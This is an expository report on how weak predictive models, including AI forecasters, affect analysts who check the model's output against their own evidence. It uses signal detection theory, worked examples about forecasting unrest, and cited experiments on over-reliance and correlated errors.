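# How Weak Predictive Models Affect Decisions When Analysts Cross-Check Their Output

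## The question and the measures needed to answer it

Many decisions rest partly on a model's prediction and partly on evidence that a person has gathered elsewhere. This report calls that person the analyst, and calls comparing the two before deciding a cross-check. Psychologists, engineers and defence researchers have asked how much of the error the analyst catches when the model is often wrong, and whether the analyst would decide better with no model at all.

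Suppose an analyst must send her superiors one forecast each month of whether a province will see serious unrest. A statistical model that uses news reports and economic data predicts unrest for the coming month, but her field reports describe busy markets and an opposition movement preoccupied with internal disputes. Over the past few years, the model's predictions have been right about 60% of the time.

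They cannot infer from the 60% how good her forecasts will be. If she ignores the model, her forecasts will be as good as they were before. If she copies it every month, they will be right 60% of the time, however good her field reports are. Most analysts would do something in between, perhaps following the model when the reports are ambiguous. The outcome then depends on how often the model is right in those months, which could be 70% or 45% of the time even if it is right 60% of the time overall.

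Answering this question takes three measures: the analyst's performance without the model (unaided), her performance with it (aided), and the model's performance without an analyst (model-alone). The model's contribution is aided minus unaided performance, and the analyst's is aided minus model-alone performance. Either can be negative. Developers usually publish only the model-alone figure, which a buyer may then compare with chance or with the unaided analyst. Neither comparison shows whether the model helps the analyst, because a model less accurate than she is can help if it adds information she lacks, and a better-than-chance model can still make her decisions worse if she trusts it too much. The break-even validity is the model accuracy at which aided performance equals unaided performance.

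McNamara, an anthropologist at Sandia National Laboratories, argued in *Why Models Don't Forecast*, a draft paper for the US National Academies, that models generate information but people make the forecasts. She concluded that an evaluation should cover the people and organisations who use a model as well as the model itself. She also distinguished forecasting from deciding, since a planner who hedges or keeps resources flexible may decide well despite a poor forecast. The operations-research text *Model Accuracy* argues, with admitted exaggeration, that a model whose main output is wrong by a factor of two can still rank the options correctly if that factor stays constant. A weak unrest model, however, errs in one direction this month and the other direction next month, so the analyst cannot correct its output by applying a constant factor.

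### Measures of model validity

Model validity is how closely a model's predictions match what happens. A low-validity model's predictions are only weakly related to the outcome, though they may still be better than chance. Suppose the unrest model has made 1,000 monthly predictions across many provinces, and unrest followed in half of those cases.

| | Unrest followed | No unrest followed | Total |
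|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted unrest | 299 (hits) | 201 (false alarms) | 500 |
| Model predicted calm | 201 (misses) | 299 (correct) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, which in this table is 598 of 1,000, or 60%. The hit rate is the share of real events that the model flagged, which is 299 of 500, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that it flagged, which is 201 of 500, or 40%. A model that guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, whether those rates are high or low, so a gap between them indicates validity. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, which is 50% here.

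The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a single prediction as evidence. For a prediction of unrest, it is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds of unrest before the prediction by this ratio gives the odds after it. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A prediction of calm has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.60, about 0.67, which lowers the probability of unrest from 50% to 40%. A prediction with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence.

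Hit and false alarm rates have a drawback as measures of validity, because they move whenever someone changes how readily the model raises a flag. Most models produce a graded score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter on scoring intelligence forecasts, set out the standard remedy. Signal detection theory separates a detector's ability to tell events from non-events from its readiness to sound the alarm. The measure of ability is d′ (d-prime):

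d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. The model's scores can be pictured as two bell curves of equal width, one for months that precede unrest and one for quiet months. The distance between their peaks is d′. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the model does no better than chance. In the table above, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, so d′ is 0.5 and the curves overlap heavily.

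With a stricter threshold, the same model might flag only 10% of quiet months, but it would catch only 22% of the months with unrest. With a looser one, it could catch 85% of the months with unrest but would raise false alarms in 70% of the quiet ones. Its d′ is 0.5 in each case. People shift their thresholds as well. McClelland gives a likely example from the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors after its crew had judged the approaching jet not to be hostile. Fourteen months later, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. If commanders had become more willing to fire, they had made misses less likely and false alarms more likely, without getting better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

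Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is a worse defect. McClelland described a workplace drug test with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, in a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Among 1,000 employees, the test catches 19 of the 20 users and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 others, so only 28% of the people it flags are users. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 19, so a positive result changes the odds that an employee uses drugs from 1:49 to 19:49. The test is an excellent detector, with a d′ of about 3.3, but its accuracy of 95% is lower than the 98% achieved by declaring every employee clean without testing anyone.

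Models that give probabilities instead of a yes or a no need different scores. *Sociocultural Behavior Sensemaking* (2014), a volume edited by Egeth, Klein and Schmorrow, covers the usual one, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, which d′ measures, is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A model that always states the base rate has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so an analyst learns nothing from it about any particular month.

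Researchers also state validity as a correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The yes-or-no predictions in the table have a correlation of 0.20 with the outcome.

### A running example

The following sections use one simplified case, in which events and non-events are equally common. The analyst, working alone from her field reports, has a d′ of 1. She receives predictions from one of three models: one as good as she is, one distinctly weaker, and one that performs at chance.

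| | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 1 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Equal model | 1 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Weak model | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Chance model | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

The figures assume that misses and false alarms are equally bad and that everyone sets the threshold midway between the two bell curves. Accuracy is then the share of a normal curve that lies below d′/2, so a d′ of 1 gives 69%. Out of 1,000 months, the unaided analyst gets about 309 wrong and the weak model about 401. The chance model contains no information about unrest, so any change in the analyst's performance when she receives its output comes from how she reacts to it.

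The example assumes equal base rates for simplicity, but serious unrest is rare in most places, and that rarity changes the results a good deal. The example also treats each model's d′ as known, which is optimistic. Bigelow and Davis (2003) observed in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* that military planners often work with models whose validity is uncertain, sometimes massively so.

The analyst's own d′ may be just as hard to obtain. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the US intelligence agencies, and found that they rarely used the agencies' own agreed probability words and often used "could". Nobody can score a forecast that something could happen, and without scores there is no measure of unaided performance to compare with aided performance.

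### Where the question arose

Signal detection theory grew out of military work on detecting aircraft by radar, and the US Army Signal Corps funded the research behind its founding paper of 1954. By the early 1970s radiologists were using it to evaluate both readers of X-rays and proposed improvements to their equipment. Alarm designers face the cross-checking problem directly, because an operator who hears a warning can usually look at the instruments before acting. Clinical psychologists study part of this problem as incremental validity, which is what a test adds to the information a clinician already has. Incremental validity is close to the difference between aided and unaided performance.

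The unrest forecaster comes from a later setting. In 2006, a US Department of Defense study concluded that the department lacked the data and models to understand the behaviour of foreign populations, a gap that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made clear. *Progress and Promise* (Boiney and Foster, 2013) reports that the department set up the Human Social Culture Behavior Modeling Program in 2008 and supported roughly 100 projects through it. The department had planned to spend $198 million on the program by 2013 but later expected to spend $121 million.

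The programme's managers did not expect highly valid models. Boiney and Foster wrote that deep uncertainty is inherent in models of social behaviour and that no amount of validation can remove it. The models were meant to make decision makers more aware of their situation and help them choose options that would work across many possible futures. Panels of experts therefore examined the factors and causal reasoning in each model, and checked that it conveyed this awareness in a way users accepted. This is a reasonable test of whether people will use a model, but it doesn't show whether the model improves their decisions, since an analyst can find a model clear and agreeable and still be misled by it.

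The programme's best-known forecasting system was the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, which estimated the monthly probability of rebellion, insurgency and three other kinds of crisis in 167 countries, up to six months ahead. Egeth and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from around 80% to over 95%, with under 5% false positives. As the drug test shows, such figures can mislead when events are rare, as these crises were. If a crisis occurs in one country-month out of twenty, a forecaster who never predicts one is 95% accurate. Another project, on conflict within the Philippines, reached 90% accuracy and caught more than 70% of events, and more than 70% of its warnings were correct. If both of those shares were exactly 70%, the event would have occurred in about one case in six, and a constant forecast of "no event" would have been 83% accurate, only seven percentage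 points below the model. All the reported figures are for the models alone, without cross-checking by analysts.

The volume makes fairly modest claims about how analysts should use the ICEWS forecasts, describing them as "essentially heuristics" meant to guide users through more data than they could search unaided. A user could open a forecast, see which variables drove it, and read the news stories behind them. This makes the model easier to question, but it is a limited cross-check, because a misleading news story distorts the forecast and also misleads the analyst. Field reports from people who have not read the same news are a better test.

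The chapter on training noted that ICEWS assigned few cases of civil war a probability above 50%, and that some of its component models apparently never went above 30%. It explained that models stay this close to the base rate when the factors they rely on are only weakly informative about the event. It added that analysts' own cultural and social information is probably less informative than they think. The analyst in the opening example may therefore have reason to doubt the field reports as well as the model. If the reports are weak evidence, checking the model against them can lead the analyst to reject a correct prediction as easily as a wrong one.

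Analysts now get such predictions from AI systems too. Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) warned that using AI to predict complex social events, and advising senior national security leaders based on the results, would become increasingly risky unless people examined how the systems were built. AI has advanced enormously since then, but analysts still cannot infer a system's d′ for unrest in one province next month from its general ability. They need a record of its forecasts and their outcomes. Cross-checking may also have become harder, because an AI system may already have drawn on much of the reporting that an analyst would use to check it, and it can produce a fluent argument for a wrong prediction as readily as for a right one.

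## What an ideal analyst can gain from a weak model

An ideal analyst knows the model's hit and false alarm rates, how reliable her own field reports are, and how often she and the model are wrong about the same cases. She uses this knowledge to weight each source correctly. No real analyst manages this, but the ideal analyst's gain from a model is the most anyone could get from it, and that gain is small when the model is weak.

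### How a prediction moves the analyst's threshold

Suppose the analyst gives each month's field reports a single score, with higher scores for stronger signs of unrest. Her scores form a bell curve centred on −0.5 for quiet months and another centred on +0.5 for months that precede unrest, which gives her a d′ of 1. Working alone, she predicts unrest when the score is above 0, midway between the two centres.

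If the weak model predicts unrest, she uses Bayes' rule to multiply the even odds of unrest by 1.5, the likelihood ratio of the prediction, before she looks at her score. She should then predict unrest unless her own reports favour calm by more than 1.5 to 1, which happens only when her score is below −0.4. If the model predicts calm, her threshold rises from 0 to +0.4. In a month when her reports are slightly worrying, with a score of 0.2, she therefore predicts whatever the model predicts. In a month with a score of 0.9, she predicts unrest in either case.

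Robinson and Sorkin set out this strategy in 1985 as the contingent criterion model, so named because the analyst's criterion, or threshold, depends on the model's output. According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, it has become the usual account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no answers. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is

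c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / dH

Here p is the probability of the event given the model's prediction alone, dH is the analyst's own d′, and c is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between her two curves. Because dH is in the denominator, an analyst whose own evidence is better moves her threshold less.

Her performance with the model is then a mixture of two situations, one in which the model has flagged the month and one in which it has not. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the experimental study *Leaving money on the table* (2026), gives the formulas:

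aided hit rate = HA × Φ(dH/2 − c₊) + (1 − HA) × Φ(dH/2 − c₋)

aided false alarm rate = FA × Φ(−dH/2 − c₊) + (1 − FA) × Φ(−dH/2 − c₋)

HA and FA are the model's hit and false alarm rates, and c₊ and c₋ are the analyst's thresholds after a yes and after a no from the model. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so Φ is the inverse of the z transform used to calculate d′.

The weak model predicts unrest in 59.9% of the months that precede it. In those months the analyst lowers her threshold and catches 81.6% of them. In the remaining 40.1% she raises her threshold and catches 54.0%. Her overall hit rate is 0.599 × 0.816 + 0.401 × 0.540, or 70.5%. The same calculation for quiet months gives a false alarm rate of 29.5%. Her accuracy is therefore 70.5%, against 69.1% without the model, and her d′ rises from 1 to 1.08.

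The two shifts are equal here only because the model's own threshold is midway between its curves. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2021) analyzed a case where a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the aid issues alerts readily, and the user and the aid both have a d′ of 1. Without the aid, the user's best threshold is −0.69. An alert lowers it to −1.32, a shift of about 0.6, while silence raises it to 0.31, a shift of about 1.0. Silence shifts the threshold more because an aid that issues alerts readily is seldom silent before a real event, which makes its silence stronger evidence than an alert.

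### How high the ceiling is

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that a user and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. For each pair of abilities, they varied the aid's threshold, adjusted the user's thresholds to match, and kept the best result. A user with a d′ of 1 reaches about 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5, about 1.3 with one whose d′ is also 1, and about 2.06 with one whose d′ is 2.

An aid that reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only yes or no, allows more. The limit is then

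d′ = √(dH² + dA²)

where dA is the aid's d′. The table converts both sets of ceilings to accuracy for the analyst in the running example.

| Model's d′ | Model alone | Ideal analyst, yes-or-no output | Ideal analyst, graded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 50.0% | 69.1% (d′ 1.00) | 69.1% (d′ 1.00) |
| 0.5 (weak) | 59.9% | 70.5% (d′ 1.08) | 71.2% (d′ 1.12) |
| 1 (equal) | 69.1% | 74.2% (d′ 1.30) | 76.0% (d′ 1.41) |
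| 2 (strong) | 84.1% | 84.8% (d′ 2.06) | 86.8% (d′ 2.24) |

Replacing the equal model with the weak one lowers the model's accuracy by nine percentage points but the ideal analyst's by less than four, because she relies on the weak model less. She moves her threshold by 0.8 in either direction with the equal model and by only 0.4 with the weak one. If the model performs at chance, she doesn't move her threshold at all, and her accuracy returns to its unaided level of 69.1%. An ideal analyst never does worse with a model than without one, but a real analyst can, by giving the model too much weight.

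The loss is small partly because even an ideal analyst gains little from the weak model. With it, the ideal analyst makes about 14 fewer errors in 1,000 monthly forecasts, or one fewer every six years. The equal model reduces errors by about 51, or one every 20 months. This helps explain why, in Bartlett and McCarley (2021), *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, a 60% reliable aid did not improve participants' performance even though they used it almost as well as anyone could.

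The reduction of 14 errors is also a net figure. Using the weak model corrects the analyst's forecast in about 75 of the 1,000 months and makes it wrong in about 61. With the equal model, the two figures are about 147 and 96. Even an analyst who uses a weak model perfectly will therefore regularly make errors she would have avoided by ignoring it. Her superiors might remember those errors and conclude that the model is harmful.

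Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, base a general theory on this kind of count. They sort cases by whether the person, the machine and the final decision were right, without assuming bell curves or any particular way of reasoning. A person and a machine together do better than either alone only if their corrections of each other's errors outweigh the new errors. Their separate accuracies alone do not determine whether this happens.

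The gain also depends on the analyst keeping track of how strong her own evidence is. If she turns her field reports into a firm yes or no before looking at the model, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and the weak model's has one of 1.5, so she should keep her verdict whenever they disagree. The model then never changes her forecast and adds no accuracy. Even the equal model adds none, since a disagreement leaves the odds exactly even. All of the gain in the table comes from months when she knows that her reports are ambiguous. Bartlett and McCarley use the name "best decides" for the cruder strategy in which the more sensitive party always decides. With a weak model, she is right 69.1% of the time under this strategy, only 1.4 points below the ideal.

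A weaker analyst gains more from a weak model. An analyst with a d′ of 0.5 is right 59.9% of the time alone and, by the contingent criterion formulas, 62.8% of the time with the model, a gain of nearly three percentage points. An analyst with a d′ of 2 gains less than half a point from the same model. A buyer who tests a weak model on trainees may therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced staff.

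For quick estimates with yes-or-no output, Meyer and Kuchar offer an approximation:

d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA)

They fitted the 0.3 to their computed results, and the formula explains 99.7% of the variation in them. It is least reliable for weak models. For the weak model in the running example, it gives 1.05 instead of 1.08, which understates an already small gain by over a third. For any model whose d′ is less than 0.3 times the analyst's, it gives a result below her unaided performance, which is impossible for an ideal analyst. The contingent criterion formulas take little longer to compute and do not have this fault.

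All these ceilings assume that the analyst's evidence stays the same whatever the model predicts. Meyer and Kuchar mention an earlier experiment whose data suggested otherwise, perhaps because people examine a situation more carefully after an alert. If a prediction of unrest makes the analyst call three more contacts, she could exceed the ceiling, but the improvement would come from the calls, which she could have made without the model. The ceilings also assume that, among months with the same outcome, the model's errors are unrelated to hers. Meyer and Kuchar think this assumption makes their figures too high, since a person and an aid often receive related information.

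### When the analyst and the model share errors

Error dependence is the tendency of the model and the analyst to be wrong on the same cases. For graded evidence, one number captures it: the correlation ρ between the analyst's score and the model's score, measured separately within months of unrest and within quiet months. The best attainable d′ is then given by

d′² = (dH² + dA² − 2ρ × dH × dA) / (1 − ρ²)

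When ρ is 0, this formula reduces to the earlier limit for graded output. For the analyst with a d′ of 1, the weak model and a ρ of 0.5, it gives (1 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 1. She therefore gains nothing from the model, even though it is better than chance and she uses it perfectly.

Subtracting dH² from both sides shows why:

d′² − dH² = (dA − ρ × dH)² / (1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so the gain is never negative. It is zero when ρ equals dA / dH, the ratio of the model's ability to the analyst's. The gain therefore falls to zero at a modest correlation when the model is weak, but only as ρ approaches 1 when the model is as able as the analyst.

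| Correlation ρ | Ideal analyst with weak model | Ideal analyst with equal model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 74.3% | 80.1% |
| 0 | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 69.7% | 73.6% |
| 0.4 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.8 | 71.2% | 70.1% |

At a correlation of 0.25, the weak model has lost almost three quarters of its value, while the equal model has lost about a third. Low validity and shared errors therefore reduce a model's value more together than either would alone.

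Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, interpret the zero-gain case by treating the person and the AI as each averaging some of the small, independent clues available. They define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose the analyst has read 20 equally informative reports and the model has processed five, so its d′ is half of hers. If its five are all among her 20, the correlation is 0.5, the overlap is 100%, and she gains nothing because she has already read everything the model used. If its five are all new to her, the correlation is 0 and she does as well as if she had read 25.

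In this framework, the ideal user gains more as the AI improves and less as the overlap or her own expertise grows. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends more on the field of work than on the particular model. If successive models draw at random on the same pool of sources, each will duplicate about the same fraction of what the person knows. An upgraded unrest model that draws on more of the same newspapers would therefore be more accurate but no more independent of an analyst who reads them.

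In the bottom row of the table, the weak model is as useful at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0, because above 0.5 the ideal analyst uses the model in reverse. Suppose a government plants alarming stories that affect her impressions somewhat and make up most of the model's input. A high score then mainly indicates that the stories are circulating, so she should discount her own alarm. This works in theory, but she has to know the correlation and both d′ values well. If she is wrong about them, she will move her threshold in the wrong direction, so in practice a weak model that shares many of her errors is useless.

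The size of the correlation varies a good deal in practice. In an early experiment, reported in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and ElRif (1997) gave a person and an alarm dependent, partly independent or fully independent information, and found that this affected how well the pair performed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) later estimated the correlation directly in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures and gave a probability for every category. The researchers then built a statistical model that treated each person's and each network's judgement as a noisy reading of the truth, estimated how much of the noise was shared,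 and combined the two judgements by Bayes' rule.

The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network less accurate than a person could therefore help that person more than a second person would, but only if its accuracy fell within a fairly narrow band. AlexNet, a weak performer in the study, did not always improve on a second human opinion. Steyvers and colleagues derived an expression of the same form as the formula above for a human–machine pair, and showed that a higher correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's.

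They also tested how much graded output improved accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, their full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% without the networks' probabilities and 73.8% without the people's confidence ratings. Removing the networks' probabilities lowered accuracy more than restricting the model to yes-or-no answers did in the running example, partly because a network choosing among 16 categories can provide more information than its first choice. These networks are now obsolete, and recognising distorted pictures has little in common with forecasting unrest. The correlation of 0.4 is best read as evidence that people and machines can make different errors when they process the same picture in different ways. If that correlation applied to the unrest analyst, the weak model would improve her accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

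### Benchmarks for an ideal user

Real forecasting records rarely follow bell curves, so recent work uses data to estimate the most an ideal analyst could gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start from a record of past cases that includes the person's judgement, the model's output and the outcome. They fit one statistical procedure that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement alone, and another that also uses the model's output. For each procedure, they work out the best decisions and their average payoff. The difference between the two payoffs is the value the model could add for an ideal user. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same kind of ideal user, a rational agent, to set an upper limit on how well anyone with the same information can perform.

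Guo and colleagues used the method to show that two models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they help an ideal user. They built two models that predicted house prices with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four features that the human participants could also interpret, such as the number of fireplaces. The other also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. The ideal user could cut her average error by 2.0 percentage points with the first model and by 4.6 with the second.

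The 421 participants in the experiment improved by 6.0 and 6.2 points, more than the ideal user did. This is possible because their improvement is measured from their raw first guesses, while the ideal user's is measured from those guesses after a statistical correction. If an analyst always overestimates the risk of unrest, a model can lower her forecasts, but she could also lower them by checking her own record. Only the improvement beyond that correction comes from information she did not have.

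The benchmark can also show how much of the available information people leave unused. Guo and colleagues examined a model that detected deepfake videos with about 65% accuracy. Its predictions held about 65% of the value that an ideal user could have extracted from the available information, while people's unaided judgements held about 15%. People who saw the model's predictions reached only about 30%. Despite its modest accuracy, the model was far more informative than its users' own judgements, and they would have done better by copying it.

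An ideal user needs more than a separate track record for each party. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered forecasters whose stated probabilities are all perfectly calibrated. They proved that any fixed rule for combining such forecasts into a yes or no will, in some settings, do worse than the least accurate forecaster. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same forecaster, except when another is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities can therefore do worse than every forecaster, and so can following whoever is most confident. Methods with guarantees rely on independent errors or on data about how the forecasters behave together. The unrest analyst therefore needs a record of her own forecasts alongside the model's for the same months.

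Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a rational user can do when she is unsure of the model's validity. If she knows the validity exactly, any new information in the model's output helps her. If she knows only that it is above some minimum, she can still guarantee herself an improvement when the model's errors are unrelated or opposite to hers. When they share errors, she can do so only if the minimum is high enough to outweigh the shared errors. By the formula for error dependence, an analyst whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the model's should lean towards its prediction if its d′ is above 0.5 and away from it if its d′ is below 0.5. If she knows only that d′ is between 0.3 and 0.7, no use of the model is sure to help.

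Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963. Statistically correcting the human forecasts reduced their average squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts left it at 0.154. The correlation of 0.963 probably overstates how much information the humans and the AI shared, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have read different sources. It also differs from ρ, which compares cases with the same outcome.

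For forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.216, and combining the AI's forecasts with the corrected human forecasts reduced the error from 0.00524 to 0.00510. Byun and Wilder also tried giving the AI different instructions. Telling it to reason differently from its first attempt reduced its own error from 0.0285 to 0.0185, but made the combined forecast slightly worse, with an error of 0.00519. Telling it to take a contrarian view raised its own error to 0.0351, but made the correlation negative and produced the best combined forecast, with an error of 0.00490. The differences are small and come from few experiments, but they are in the direction the theory predicts, with the least accurate version of the AI being the most useful to an ideal user.

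## How the weight given to the model turns a gain into a loss

Having a model cannot make an ideal analyst's decisions worse, because she gives it exactly the weight it deserves. A real analyst has to guess that weight, and Meyer and Kuchar worked out how much a wrong guess harms her decisions. They expressed an analyst's trust as the gap between her two thresholds, one for a yes from the model and one for a no, divided by the gap an ideal analyst would leave. A ratio of 1 means her trust is right, and 0 means she ignores the model. As the ratio grows, she comes closer to copying the model.

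In the running example the calculation takes one line. Suppose the model is right in a share a of all months, and the analyst moves her threshold a distance s in favour of whatever it predicts. Then

aided accuracy = a × Φ(dH/2 + s) + (1 − a) × Φ(dH/2 − s)

The first term covers the months when the model is right and the shift helps her, and the second covers the months when the model is wrong and the shift misleads her. For the weak model the best s is 0.4, which gives the overall accuracy of 70.5% worked out earlier. At that setting she is right in 81.6% of the months when the model is right and in 54.0% of the months when it is wrong. If she doubles the shift to 0.8, her accuracy rises to 90.3% when the model is right but drops to 38.2% when it is wrong, and her overall accuracy falls to 69.4%.

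| Weight given to the model | Weak model (d′ 0.5) | Equal model (d′ 1) | Strong model (d′ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Half the right weight | 70.2% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| The right weight | 70.5% | 74.2% | 84.8% |
| Twice the right weight | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.2% |
| Three times the right weight | 66.9% | 69.9% | 84.1% |
| She copies the model | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

If the analyst gives the weak model too little weight, she loses at most the 1.4 points it could have added, and at half the right weight she still keeps three quarters of them. If she gives it too much weight, she can lose 10.6 points. At about 2.1 times the right weight, the whole gain is gone, and beyond that she would do better with no model. An error of that size is easy to make, because she only has to mistake a model that is right 60% of the time for one that is right 70% of the time. She would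 then move her threshold by 0.85, which is correct for the 70% model, with its likelihood ratio of 2.3.

The asymmetry reverses when the model is better than the analyst. She loses almost 16 points of accuracy by ignoring the strong model, but less than one by copying it. With the equal model, no weight takes her below her unaided accuracy, since even copying it would match that accuracy. Meyer and Kuchar therefore advised designers to worry most about misplaced trust when the person and the aid differ considerably in ability.

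Her superiors could look for over-reliance by counting how often her forecasts match the model's. If she never looked at the weak model, she would agree with it in 54% of months by coincidence. An ideal user would agree in 67%, and an analyst who gave the model just enough weight to erase the gain would agree in 80%. These figures assume that she and the model use different sources, because shared sources would raise agreement without any over-reliance.

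An analyst can give the weak model the right weight on average and still lose most of the possible gain. If she ignores the model in half of the months and gives it twice the right weight in the other half, she is right 69.3% of the time and keeps only about a tenth of that gain.

### When the analyst is mistaken about validity

An analyst usually goes wrong because she is mistaken about the model's accuracy, even though she acts sensibly on what she believes. She may have read a developer's accuracy figure from a different region, or the model may have become less accurate since she learned to trust it. The same formula covers this case, with her belief setting s and the model's actual accuracy setting a.

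Take an analyst who treats every model as her equal. She moves her threshold by 0.81, which makes her right in 90.4% of the months when the model is right and in 37.9% of the months when it is wrong. What follows depends on how often each kind of month occurs:

- if the model's d′ really is 1, 0.691 × 0.904 + 0.309 × 0.379 = 74.2%
- if it is 0.5, 0.599 × 0.904 + 0.401 × 0.379 = 69.4%
- if it is 0, 0.500 × 0.904 + 0.500 × 0.379 = 64.2%

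Repeating this for other beliefs gives the full table.

| She treats the model as | Actual d′ 0 | Actual d′ 0.5 | Actual d′ 1 | Actual d′ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (d′ 0) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Weak (d′ 0.5) | 67.8% | 70.5% | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| Equal (d′ 1) | 64.2% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Strong (d′ 2) | 55.3% | 63.8% | 71.8% | 84.8% |

Each row also shows how much a model's decline affects the analyst's decisions. Suppose the unrest model starts out as accurate as she is, and then a government closes the newspapers it depends on. If she doesn't know and keeps trusting it as before, her accuracy falls by 0.52 points for every point the model loses. She loses less than the model because she also uses her field reports. An analyst who believed the model was strong would lose 0.86 points per point, and one who believed it was weak would lose 0.28.

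When the analyst does not know the model's validity, treating it as weak is a precaution that sacrifices little accuracy. Suppose the model is equally likely to be worthless or as good as she is. If she treats it as an equal, she will be right 69.2% of the time on average, hardly better than without it, compared with 70.4% if she treats it as weak. Because her accuracy depends linearly on the model's accuracy, the best policy is to weight the model by its expected accuracy, which here is just under 60%.

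### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have tested this mostly with simulated factory tasks, in which a participant judges whether a product or process is sound, with a warning light as a second opinion. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students did such a task with warnings of differing validity, some of them worthless. The students partly adjusted to the differences but kept responding to the worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. These were hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information the students were judging. An analyst whose software prints the forecast on top of her field reports may have the same difficulty.

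A second experiment from the same year suggests the opposite. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, Maltz and Meyer (2001) showed participants a red or green light, then flashed a temperature reading so briefly that they had to concentrate to catch it. Participants lost heavily if they kept production going at a dangerous temperature. They tended to ignore the worthless and low-validity lights and relied only on the highly valid ones, perhaps because having to concentrate on the reading made a poor light easier to disregard. Meyer and Kuchar later summarised both experiments as evidence that people keep responding to worthless warnings, which fits the first much better than the second.

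Even so, the lights in Maltz and Meyer's experiment changed how willing participants were to take risks in general. Such a change can reduce accuracy by itself. If the mere presence of a model leads the unrest analyst to lower her threshold by 0.4 every month, whatever the model predicts, her accuracy falls from 69.1% to 67.8%, the same loss as if she had mistaken a worthless model for a weak one.

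People usually give better aids too little weight. *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues* (Botzer, Meyer and Parmet, 2013) reports two experiments in which participants sorted items into intact and faulty, with cues of medium or high validity in half of the blocks. Participants responded more strongly to the high-validity cues, but according to Meyer and Kuchar, the difference was clearly smaller than it would have been for an ideal user. Participants also reported working as hard with the medium-validity cues as with no cues.

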